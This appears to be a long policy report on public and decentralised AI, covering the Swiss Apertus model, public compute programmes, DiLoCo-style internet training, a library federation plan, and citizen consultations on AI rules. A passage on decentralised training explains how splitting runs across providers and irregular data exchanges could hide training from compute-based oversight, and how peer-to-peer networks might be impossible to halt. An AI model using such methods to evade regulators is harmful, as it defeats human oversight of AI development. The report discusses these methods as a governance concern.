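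The first version came out in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. According to *Swiss universities unveil fully open source AI model*, the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and 40% of the data was not in English. The team also published the training data and methods, which very few developers do.

These figures are enough to estimate how large the project was. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token, so the larger model needed about

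6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations

Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. So in 2025 a group of public institutions trained a model with about a third of the computation used for the leading model of two years earlier. That is a considerable achievement for a small country, but the leading models had advanced a long way since GPT-4.

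The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider. Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. Researchers at EPFL have built medical models on it. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes these uses and a new version that can also process images and audio.

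A trained model also costs money to run. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* explains how a project found the computing power to offer Apertus online. Partners in at least five countries provided more than 115,000 hours of chip time for the first month, equivalent to about 160 chips running day and night. Public AI compares this to what a city the size of Geneva uses. OpenAI, which has around a billion users, had roughly 870,000 H100 equivalents for serving customers at the end of 2025, assuming half of its compute went to them. A public chatbot for a whole continent would therefore need a large and permanent budget, even if the model were free.

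Amazon Web Services is the first partner on Public AI's list, so a publicly owned model like Apertus can still run partly on a large company's computers. Because Apertus is open, Public AI could move it elsewhere if Amazon withdrew, but the free computing time would be harder to replace.

### Public computing power for researchers

Many researchers need chips more than a finished model. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers access to computing power, data and models. More than 25 private partners take part. Its pilot began in January 2024 and has supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF.

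NSF is now turning the pilot into a lasting programme. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run an operations centre (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). The money will pay for a national portal, training, user support and coordination among the organisations that supply the computers. NSF is also launching a $100 million programme of regional computing hubs, starting with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).

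These programmes help university departments a great deal but hardly change the balance between universities and companies. The federal resource has about 5,000 H100 chips, according to California Compute, the website of a coalition that wants more public computing. OpenAI could use about 350 times as many at the end of 2025. If the roughly 900 teams and educators that the pilot has served had all used it at once, each would have had five or six chips. That is enough to adapt an existing model or study a small one, but not to check a frontier developer's results by repeating the training.

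Other governments have spent more. California Compute lists $400 million for Empire AI, a group of universities in New York State, £300 million for a British programme, and €7 billion from 2021 to 2027 for the European Union's shared supercomputers, which researchers can use for free. In July 2026 the American government pledged $5 billion for AI in publicly supported science. But federal research funding as a whole will probably fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), so some of the new money may come at the expense of other research.

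California's CalCompute programme shows how slowly public computing can arrive. A state law of September 2025 calls for a state-owned public cloud, preferably housed within the University of California. The text of the law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives a 14-member consortium until 1 January 2027 to report on cost, governance and who should be allowed to use the cloud. The unpaid members would come from universities, trade unions, public interest groups and the technology field.

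However, the law takes effect only when the legislature funds it. According to the website California Compute, the legislature had not funded it by May 2026, and the consortium's seats were still empty. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an official page that tracks the report, showed no filing in August. The coalition behind the website, which also calls itself CalCompute, decided to write its own report and asked donors for about $13,700, most of it to rent computing power. The coalition is not the official consortium, and the legislature has no duty to act on its report.

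California could rent or buy the chips for a public cloud quite quickly if it chose to, so the delay isn't a reason to think the project is technically difficult. A company's board can approve a data centre in an afternoon, but a public programme has to win a vote, often every year, from legislators with many other uses for the money.

### Konwinski's research commons

Andy Konwinski, who objected to Anthropic's hidden safeguard, proposes a research commons more ambitious than NAIRR. Universities produced many of the ideas behind modern AI, but Konwinski says they can barely get access to the systems built on those ideas. The commons would give leading scientists from many institutions frontier-scale computing power, the best models and enough engineers to use them. Governments, charities and companies would contribute. Konwinski hasn't said how much money the commons would need or who would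 own it.

He argues that the early internet could also have become a closed system under a few telecoms and computing companies. It stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf, who helped develop its protocols, and Tim Berners-Lee, who designed the web, made choices that let anyone build on their work.

The comparison supports his claim that people can choose openness, but it makes the task look cheaper than it is. A protocol is a set of rules that a million people can follow at no extra cost to its inventor. But two teams can't use the same chip at full power at the same time, so a commons would have to keep buying chips and deciding whose experiments came first.

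Konwinski accepts that the commons would never match the largest companies' budgets. He thinks this scarcity could help, because researchers who can't simply make models larger may find better designs, tests or ways to align AI. That is plausible, but as Karpathy warned OpenAI's founders, published advances are most useful to whoever has the most computing power. Everyone gains if the leading developers adopt a published safety method, but a more efficient way to train models could increase those developers' advantage.

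Deciding who owns such a system may be harder than paying for it. Stanger once thought universities should govern it but has changed her mind, because the leading ones now depend on frontier developers for computing power and research credits. A university that needs Microsoft's servers would struggle to write rules that Microsoft disliked. NAIRR has the same weakness, and so would a commons that relied on companies' gifts. The commons would be safest if it owned enough chips to keep working if every company left.

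Some people want a public body to compete at the frontier. Public AI promotes a plan for an "Airbus for AI", a new laboratory that several countries would build from their national laboratories and leading companies. European governments created Airbus in much the same way to compete with Boeing. Airbus succeeded, but it took decades and a great deal of public money, and AI models, unlike aircraft, can go out of date in a few months.

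### How to train a model over the internet

Another way to build AI without large companies is to combine computers that many people already own. This is difficult because computers training one model have to exchange a huge amount of data.

Suppose several owners each hold a full copy of a model with 10 billion weights. Each copy processes different text and works out how its weights should change. The owners have to combine these changes, or they would soon have several different models. At two bytes per weight, an exchange involves 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, and takes 160 seconds over a connection of one gigabit per second. In ordinary training, the copies exchange changes after every step. If the calculations for a step took 10 seconds, the chips would sit idle 94% of the time. Data centres avoid this with special links between servers that can be hundreds of times faster.

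DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, gets around the slow connection by making the exchanges rare:

1. All the owners start with the same weights.
2. Each trains its copy alone for 500 steps.
3. Each works out how far its weights have moved since the start and sends the difference to the others.
4. A second calculation averages the differences, carries over some of the direction of earlier rounds, and produces new shared weights.
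5. Everyone replaces their own copy with the new weights and starts again.

The cost of the exchange is then spread over all the steps in a round:

exchange time per step = 160 seconds ÷ 500 ≈ 0.3 seconds

With 10-second steps, the chips would now be idle only about 3% of the time, so someone with a fast internet connection can take part in a kind of training that used to require a data centre's network.

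However, copies that train alone for longer drift further apart, and averaging them may lose some of what each has learned. The start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research have each trained a model of about 10 billion weights on chips scattered over several continents. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) found that these models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size, but added that the start-ups mainly wanted to show that such training was possible, so later models might do better.

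One of these models was Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, whose copies exchanged data only once every 38 minutes. It processed about a trillion tokens, so by the same rule of thumb, training it took about 6 × 10^22 operations. Apertus took about 100 times as many operations as INTELLECT-1, and GPT-4 about 350 times as many. These figures are from 2024 and 2025. By the middle of 2025, start-ups in the field had raised a total of about $145 million, and Prime Intellect was aiming to match o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, by the end of the year.

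Memory is another obstacle to ordinary people taking part, because DiLoCo requires every participant to hold the whole model. Training takes around 16 bytes of memory per weight, since the computer has to store several other numbers along with the weight itself. A model of 10 billion weights needs 160 gigabytes, which is the memory of two H100 chips and far more than a gaming computer has. With a trillion weights, each participant would need 200 of these chips, and each exchange over the same connection would take more than four hours. The owners in a frontier-sized run would therefore be companies, universities and governments with their own clusters.

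Several owners could instead hold different parts of one model, but they would have to communicate far more often than if each held a full copy. Kryś and colleagues say it's still unclear whether researchers can reduce that communication as much as DiLoCo does for full copies.

There is spare hardware. Folding@home, which runs medical research on volunteers' computers, had 280,000 graphics chips at its peak. Most would be poorly suited to training a large AI model, but the project shows that many people will contribute to a cause they believe in.

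Large companies can use the same methods more easily. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training, and reserve "decentralised" for runs with many independent owners and nobody in charge. The researchers expect the largest companies to keep their lead, since any method that helps volunteers also helps a company with a million chips. Training over the internet therefore makes it cheaper for others to enter the field but does little to reduce that lead.

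Distributed training may have an advantage with private data. Hospitals, for example, are often unwilling to send patients' records to a technology company, and a large company can't easily overcome that reluctance with money. If each hospital trained a copy of a model on its own computers and shared only the changes to the weights, the records would never have to leave the hospital. The changes can still reveal something about the data, so hospitals would need further protection.

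### Why cryptocurrency comes into it

When strangers train a model together, some of them may send in false results or claim payment for work they haven't done. A company would dismiss them, but a network without a manager needs another way to check the work and pay for it. Many of these projects therefore use a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that no single member can alter.

The Sentient Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for open AI owned by the people who contribute to it, grew out of the cryptocurrency industry. Sandeep Nailwal, who co-founded the blockchain network Polygon, helped to start Sentient, and its early backers included Pantera Capital, which invests in cryptocurrency.

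These ties give people a reason to promote decentralised AI whether or not it works, though they don't make the arguments for it wrong. Someone who holds a project's tokens gains when their price rises, and excitement can raise the price long before the project has a good model. Tokens can also concentrate control, which they are supposed to prevent. If votes depend on how many tokens a person holds, the founders and early investors may control the network much as they would control a company.

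In *Counterweights and Complementarities*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that blockchains can counteract AI's tendency to centralise by letting people pool data, trade computing power and check how a model was trained. But they acknowledge that using a blockchain "does not guarantee decentralization", since the result depends on how people design and govern it. Their first proposal is for governments to fund open-source models and data, which doesn't require a blockchain.

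### A network that nobody can switch off

The most serious objection to decentralised training is that, if it succeeded, it could produce models that governments would find hard to control. A government can inspect a data centre, fine its owner or cut off its electricity. Kryś and colleagues point out that even open-weight models are easier to restrain than they seem, because running one for many people still takes expensive computers in places that officials can find. In a true peer-to-peer network, participants would train and run the model together, newcomers could join without permission, and the network would keep running if some participants left. No project had achieved this by mid-2025, but several were trying.

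Low-communication training also makes large training runs easier to hide. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A developer could split a large run among several cloud providers so that each saw only a small, innocent-looking job. Providers that compared records might notice regular bursts of data between them, but bursts 38 minutes apart would be hard to spot, and the developer could deliberately make them less regular. This weakens proposals such as Belfield's that rely on watching a few large sites, although controls on chips would still limit how much training anyone could do.

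This objection is about governance, because a network without a coordinator spreads the building of AI, and perhaps its ownership, but may leave no one able to stop the system. Its members would not be in control by Chin and colleagues' definition, because they couldn't intervene. That would be no more democratic than a company with an unaccountable board, and a court could at least issue an order to the board.

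How much this matters depends on what the network can build. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to act if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and people develop defences in the meantime. That is surely right for models the size of the early runs, since anyone who wanted a model for harmful purposes could download a far better one from a Chinese company. It would no longer be right if governments persuaded companies to withhold their most dangerous weights and a network then trained an equivalent. A sensible network would agree in advance on who could halt a run and on what grounds, though its keenest supporters would see that as giving up the main point.

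### What $50 to $75 billion would buy

Stanger's plan for public libraries is the most detailed proposal for combining local ownership with substantial funding. Each library would have an AI system trained on its collections and its community's records. She takes the design from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green of Oxford, who call such a system a Kami.

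In Stanger's example, a county historical society runs one. A woman looking for her grandmother's farm gets answers that cite the box and folder where each document is kept, and when she corrects the date of a photograph, the correction goes into the archive. The system has a limit on its computing power and a three-year charter, and it shuts down unless the society's board votes to renew the charter. Libraries are well suited to running such systems because Americans still trust them and about 9,000 separately governed library systems already share catalogues and lend to one another without a company in charge.

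She estimates that 100 to 150 founding institutions would cost about $10 million each, or $1 billion to $1.5 billion in total, over three years. She puts the cost of the full federation at $50 billion to $75 billion over five years. Large technology companies will spend an estimated $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. The table compares that sum with her figures and those for two other programmes.

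| Programme | Average per year | Share of $700 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Founding libraries | $0.33–0.5 billion | 0.05–0.07% |
| Current AI, if it reaches its target | $0.5 billion | 0.07% |
| European shared supercomputers | €1 billion | about 0.2% |
| Full library federation | $10–15 billion | 1.4–2.1% |

Stanger calculated these costs herself and provides the full derivation only on request, so they could be far off. But even if the federation cost twice as much, it would still cost less than 5% of what the companies spend, so a lack of money in the country is not a reason to call public AI impractical.

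The comparison also makes the plan look more affordable than it is, because companies expect to recover their spending from customers and taxpayers would get no such return. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year, the plan would cost more than the entire NSF budget, which has been about $9 billion in recent years. The main obstacle is political, since a legislature that has yet to fund CalCompute's first report will not soon build something on this scale.

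The federation's budget would not be enough to reach parity with the large companies either. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, so the federation's annual budget would have covered three to five months of that spending. Anthropic's rivals spend similar amounts, and the sums are rising.

The money would buy a useful system, though one some way behind the leading developers' systems. The federation might spend $500 million, a twentieth of its smaller annual budget, on a final training run about as expensive as any up to July 2026. It could not afford all the leaders' experiments, but it could copy much of what had worked for them.

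This works only if the libraries pool their money. Split equally among 9,000 libraries, the budget would give each one $1.1 million to $1.7 million a year, enough for some staff and servers but not for training a large model. The federation would need a central laboratory, and the libraries would have to decide who ran it. Without one, they would have to adapt models that companies chose to publish, which is much cheaper, but they would have to wait for the companies to release new ones.

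*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) suggests combining smaller specialist models, thousands of which already exist, instead of relying on one giant model. A program called a router would send each question to the model most likely to answer it well, and other models, called judges, would rate all the specialists for accuracy, bias and other qualities. A library could then add a model covering only local history to a much more capable system.

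Their argument draws on Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that the majority vote of a group of independent judges, each right more often than not, is more reliable than any one of them. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, a majority of them will be right 78% of the time. But the judges have to make different mistakes, and many AI models learn from the same web pages or from one another's outputs. If all three judges made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 70% of the time. Several of the paper's authors work for Martian, a company that builds routers. Whoever runs the router decides which models get any questions, so the libraries would do well to run their own.

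### Independence without parity

Most people who build public AI say they aren't trying to catch up with the large companies. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, says it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" but about giving organisations something trustworthy to build on. Bdeir similarly said that "scale is not always the measure" when asked about the size of her grants.

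This is a good reply to the charge of impracticality. A canton translating confidential documents can manage without the best model in the world, as long as its model is good enough and no supplier can alter it, withdraw it or read the documents. Older models are often good enough for such work. A public model also gives its users an alternative, which makes it harder for a company to impose bad terms on them.

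Running a large model on one's own computer is also becoming cheaper. Stanger mentions a new laptop chip that can run a model with 120 billion weights, considerably more than the larger Apertus model has. She warns that an AI agent on a person's own machine may still follow rules that its maker wrote and can change. Owning the computer is therefore not enough to be independent of the maker, and a public model whose data and code anyone can inspect would become more valuable as such hardware spreads.

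But independence does not address Forethought's main fear, which is that a few people will have AI far more capable than anyone else's. A translation service in Ticino would not help a legislator find a hidden loyalty in a military system, or help an auditor judge what a frontier developer's newest model can do. To do either, outsiders need their own model close to the frontier or a legal right to examine the companies' models, which would cost far less than $50 billion.

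## Letting citizens decide how AI systems behave

A legal right to examine the companies' models would help auditors and legislators, but they would not learn from it how the public wants those models to behave. Since 2023, researchers, companies and Taiwan's government have tried to find out by asking samples of ordinary people.

### Progress, safety and participation

Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, to give people a say in how powerful technologies develop. CIP's founding essay argues that people planning for such technologies usually assume they must give up one of progress, safety and participation to get the other two.

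"Capitalist acceleration" gives up safety. Start-ups build whatever investors will fund, and the public takes part only through what it buys and invests in. "Authoritarian technocracy" gives up participation, because a few companies or states hold the dangerous technology and closely watch everyone else. "Shared stagnation" gives up progress, because communities make decisions together but neglect useful technologies such as nuclear power. Few people would describe their own position in these terms, but the same choice comes up in the debate about merging the frontier developers, where the case for safety usually involves trusting a small group.

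CIP thinks societies can have all three. People invented elections and markets to make collective decisions, and they can invent better methods. An election reduces a voter's opinions to one choice every few years, while online tools can collect thousands of people's views on hundreds of specific questions. Participation may also improve safety, since the people a technology harms are well placed to recognise the harm. CIP accepts that some trade-offs will remain, but it wants people to base them on evidence rather than assume them from the start.

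CIP's research programme has not yet proved that the three goals are compatible. CIP wants to discover what people value and to build institutions that act on those values, such as companies that cap their investors' returns, as OpenAI once did. Its best-known experiment focused mainly on discovering the values.

### How 1,002 Americans wrote rules for a chatbot

In 2023 CIP persuaded Anthropic to train a model on principles the public had written. The experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, adapted Anthropic's existing training method, in which a written list of principles serves as the model's "constitution". The model writes two answers to a prompt, another model picks the one that better fits a principle, and training rewards answers like the one picked. CIP explained in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that it chose this method because people without technical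 training can read the principles and suggest their own. Until then, Anthropic's employees had chosen Claude's principles, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the company's tools did not track. The researchers admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because people in trials without this filter had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. They assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans already knew of ChatGPT. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT have never discussed it with anyone, so the sample probably represented Americans with an interest in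 AI better than Americans in general.

The participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Each person could agree, disagree or pass, and had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

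CIP then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything it considered irrelevant or technically impossible, leaving 275 statements. One rejected statement would have kept AI away from people with criminal records. Removing it made sense because a list of principles for choosing between two answers can't settle who may use the model, but it also meant that the public could not use this process to say who should have access.

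Polis sorted the voters by how they had voted and found two groups, of 708 and 386 people. (These add up to more than 1,002, probably because they include participants whom the researchers later removed as invalid.) The researchers scored each statement by its support in both groups:

consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Suppose everyone in the larger group and half of the smaller one agreed with a statement. About 82% of all voters would support it, but its score would be only 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723, so they would have rejected it. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with an average of 0.64 and a median of 0.70.

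*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. This criticism is only partly fair, because the larger group could not outvote the smaller one. However, the formula protects only the groups that Polis finds, so a minority spread across both groups would have had no such protection.

The researchers chose the threshold for practical rather than democratic reasons. It produced 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, and they knew that training worked with a constitution of about that length. They merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". After merging, an idea that many people had submitted had no more weight than one submitted by a single person. Anthropic's October 2023 post *Collective Constitutional AI* says the team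 was unsure whether this was right.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public emphasised objectivity and access for people with disabilities more, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The two groups agreed on most statements, but the method also removed the questions that divided them. The rejected statements included one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, so the finished constitution took neither side.

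### How the public's model compared with Anthropic's

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. Human raters chatted with two models at once and chose the better answer, making 500 comparisons for each pair. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, a type of rating borrowed from chess, and set the score of an existing product, Claude Instant 1.2, to zero.

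| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The models were equally capable. In 2023 Anthropic reported no significant difference in harmlessness either, but Huang and colleagues later described Anthropic's version as better by a margin that was only just significant. The gap was 22 Elo points, which is small: raters would prefer Anthropic's version about 53% of the time.

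The public's model showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. It was also more willing to answer factual questions whose answers some people dispute. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

On political questions, though, the public's model more often declined to give an opinion. Its answers were therefore two to three percentage points less similar to those of real Americans, for every political group from very liberal to very conservative. This is not necessarily a failure, since the participants had asked for an impartial assistant, which is different from one that shares their opinions.

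The researchers did not directly test whether either model followed its constitution. They also used the same training prompts for both, which Anthropic called "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those prompts. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle. Without that research, people who help write a constitution cannot tell whether their rules have had any effect.

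### What Anthropic and OpenAI did next

Anthropic adopted one principle from the experiment. TIME reported that the company told the live version of Claude to consider people with disabilities and make its responses accessible to them. Huang left CIP in September 2024 to join the Anthropic team that had worked on the experiment. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new, much longer constitution for Claude, written mainly by its own staff.

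OpenAI began by funding outside experiments in May 2023, when its non-profit offered ten grants of $100,000 for democratic ways to decide what rules AI should follow, "within the bounds defined by the law" (*Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reported that it had chosen the ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. The teams built tools for video discussions, for public audits of models and for turning people's beliefs into training data. Many found that public opinion changed frequently, according to The Decoder, so a company that asked only once could soon be following outdated instructions. Rappler reported that 85% of participants in one team's study supported a clause requiring regular updates to the policy they had chosen.

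After the grants, OpenAI ran its own pilot studies with around 1,000 people, described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* reported on a larger exercise with more than 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English, which excluded most of the world's population.

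OpenAI asked these people to rank answers instead of writing rules. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained why. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

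OpenAI's researchers and a model proposed changes to the Spec based on these disagreements. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. It did not check the final proposals with the participants, and acknowledged that it might have misread their intentions. It also said it was less likely to accept changes to the highest-ranking rules, so the public had the least influence over them.

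CIP has since moved on to repeated surveys, called Global Dialogues, that ask people in dozens of countries about their hopes and fears about AI and how they use it. These correct one weakness of the 2023 experiment, whose participants were all American, but surveys on their own don't oblige developers to do anything.

### Taiwan's assembly of 447 citizens

Taiwan's digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, held a national online assembly on 23 March 2024. Stanger describes it as a response to a flood of deepfake investment scams, but its official subject was broader. According to *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants discussed how large platforms should use AI against false information, deepfakes and forged media, and whether to rely more on self-regulation or government supervision.

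According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, officials sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people and received 1,760 valid replies. From these they selected a sample matching the population by age, gender and region, and they separately recruited some digital professionals. On the day of the assembly, 447 people met in 44 online groups. They had a handbook with arguments for and against each proposal, discussed the options, questioned eight experts, and answered the same questionnaire before and after.

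Inviting people at random doesn't make them equally likely to accept. Fewer than 1% of the people who got a text gave a valid reply, which helps explain why the participants were unusually well educated. About 88% had been to college or graduate school.

The discussion reduced support for making platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data by 27.5 percentage points, to 55.6%. It slightly raised support for making them detect AI-generated content, to 89%. An ordinary poll would have recorded strong support for disclosing algorithms, and a legislator who relied on it might have passed a law that people liked less once they had thought about it.

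Tang has since claimed that the assembly directly affected the law. In one talk Tang said that more than 85% of the participants were happy with a bundle of policies, "So, it became law." The ministry's report gives separate results for each proposal and mentions no vote on a bundle. Some of the legislation was already under way. Tang has counted a digital signature law among the results, but the Taipei Times (2024) quoted the minister urging legislators to pass amendments to the existing signature law about two weeks before the assembly met.

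The Cabinet approved its anti-fraud bill on 9 May, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024), and the legislature passed it in July. In its report, the ministry says only that the citizens' views correspond to the draft. The assembly probably gave the government evidence of public support and may have shaped some details, but the published record doesn't show that it caused the law.

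The law does bind the companies. Platforms must verify who their advertisers are and publish plans to prevent fraud, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. The newspaper also reported that in May 2025 the ministry imposed its first fine under the law, NT$1 million (about $33,000), on Meta for twice failing to disclose who was behind Facebook advertisements and who had paid for them. Meta could easily afford that, but the ministry could fine it again if it did not correct the advertisements. Tang says scam advertisements that impersonated people fell by more than 94% within a year of the law taking effect. Some of the criminals may have switched to other methods, but the drop is still a much larger result than any company's consultation has produced.

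### Why votes can fail to give an answer

After the Taiwanese discussion, 85.3% of participants agreed that large platforms should bear the primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. At least 71.5% must have agreed with both, though only one of them can be primary. This can happen when people approve or reject proposals one at a time, because they don't have to choose between them.

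Asking people to rank the options solves that problem but can create another. Suppose three voters are deciding what a chatbot should do when someone asks about a divisive political issue.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Decline to answer | Present both sides | Give its own view |
| Ben | Present both sides | Give its own view | Decline to answer |
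| Chloe | Give its own view | Decline to answer | Present both sides |

Each ranking is reasonable. Chloe, for example, wants a frank answer, and would rather the chatbot declined than presented both sides. Ana also prefers declining to presenting both sides, so declining wins that vote by two to one. Ana and Ben prefer presenting both sides to giving a view, but Ben and Chloe prefer giving a view to declining. Whatever the chatbot does, two of the three voters would prefer something else.

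If the voters compare two options and then put the winner against the third, the order determines the result. Starting with declining against presenting both sides makes "give its own view" the final winner, and the other two starting pairs produce the other two results. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the outcome without voting. With three options, such a cycle can also arise in any group of five or more voters, though not every vote produces one.

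Huang and colleagues avoided such cycles by having people judge each statement separately, but principles can still conflict when a model applies them. For example, a full answer may be more helpful and a cautious one safer. The participants never said which should take priority, and the researchers acknowledged that they had left these trade-offs to the model.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, analyse such problems with social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. They represent an AI system as a function that takes a request and everyone's stated preferences and produces an answer. They then adapt standard tests of a fair voting method:

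- *Participation:* nobody should get a worse result by stating a preference than by staying silent.
- *Unanimity:* the system should not choose an answer if everyone prefers another available one.
- *Majority:* it should not choose an answer if most people prefer another available one.

No system could pass the majority test in the chatbot example, because for each option, a majority prefers another. All three options pass the unanimity test. Bachmann and colleagues don't work through a cycle like this, but their general approach would help with one. They propose measuring how often a system fails each test rather than requiring that it never fail. A designer could then compare two systems on thousands of requests, even if every option failed a test on some of them.

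They also suggest comparing the system's answer with the one it would have given without considering anyone's preferences. If people prefer the second answer, consulting them has made things worse. Someone should also check over time whether the same group keeps losing. A group with 20% of the members should be able to influence about 20% of the decisions.

Bachmann and colleagues criticise Collective Constitutional AI for offering no formal guarantees, and compare choosing a constitution to electing a committee. Under a proportional rule, the smaller of the two groups in that experiment, with 35% of the members, might have chosen about 33 of the 95 ideas. That group would have been better represented, but the constitution might then have required the model to favour both individual liberty and the common good. Proportional rules suit a parliament because its members can argue and bargain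 afterwards, but with a constitution someone would still have to decide which principle takes priority.

### Being consulted and having power

Even a perfect voting method would give people no power if the company could ignore the result. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a system that ignores everyone still treats them equally. They cite the Democracy Levels Framework, which ranks public involvement from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. They argue that control depends on who takes part, at which stage, which decisions are open to them, and how their input affects the outcome. Their own model leaves the developer out of the group whose preferences count, because the developer has a different kind of influence and ultimately decides how the system works.

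| Exercise | Who set the question | Who decided what to do with the answers | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | CIP and Anthropic | Anthropic | One principle in Claude's rules |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Some parts of the Model Spec |
| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | The digital ministry | The Cabinet and legislature | Contributed to a law with fines |

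The companies' exercises were consultations, and nothing obliged Anthropic or OpenAI to use the answers or ask again. Participants could help decide how a chatbot should talk about politics, but not whether the developer should train a more powerful model, whom it should sell to or how fast it should proceed. By the conditions Chin and colleagues set for being in control, participants had a small part in deciding but could not check what the company did or stop it.

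Consultation could even make public control less likely if it persuades people that they already have it. Huang and colleagues warn that their method could distract attention from the need for public input into how companies govern themselves.

Supporters can reply that consultation is still useful. The change to Claude's rules may help many disabled users, although it is only one principle. Publishing a constitution also lets outsiders see what a company intends and argue about it, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* emphasises. Legislators would be unwise to make an untested procedure binding, because the experiments have already revealed problems with screening, wording and training that would have been much harder to correct in a law.

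These are good reasons to run more experiments, but they don't refute the charge that a company will follow the public's advice only when it loses little by doing so. A developer gives up little by making its model consider disabled users. If an assembly asked it to delay a profitable release by six months, its directors would have to weigh that request against their investors' interests. No company has yet let a citizens' assembly decide on such a delay.

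Taiwan's experience suggests a way around this. In April 2024 Tang presented the assembly's conclusions to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the ministry published the transcript as *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*. Meta's and Google's representatives supported the general aims and described labelling systems they had already started to build. Tang also told the companies that the ministry had that week become the regulator of large advertising platforms, which gave them a reason to pay attention even if they disliked the assembly's conclusions.

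### Whether the public knows enough

Many people would object to giving the public this power over a subject few people understand. The experiments partly support this objection. Participants in Anthropic's trial were confused until the researchers screened for familiarity with AI. In Taiwan, an afternoon with experts and a handbook raised the average score on a knowledge quiz only from 3.5 to 4.0 correct answers.

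OpenAI also noticed that judging one conversation at a time made it easy for its participants to approve an answer that was harmless on its own. They had no particular reason to consider what would happen if someone used the same permission to send personalised propaganda to millions of people.

The best reply is to separate questions of fact from questions of value. Citizens can't say how to design a neural network, but they are as qualified as engineers to say whether a chatbot should flatter its users, or how much privacy to give up for better security. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that people state what they want from a system, such as low energy use or decisions that someone can explain, and that experts look for designs that provide it. If a subject is too technical even for that, people could choose organisations to represent them.

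Participants also learn and change their minds, as the large shift on algorithms in Taiwan shows. Taking part in one of the projects OpenAI funded made people more likely to think that the public could help guide AI, though their increased confidence doesn't show that the public is competent to do so. The more participants learn, the more influence the organisers have, because people who start out knowing little depend on whoever chooses the experts and writes the handbook.

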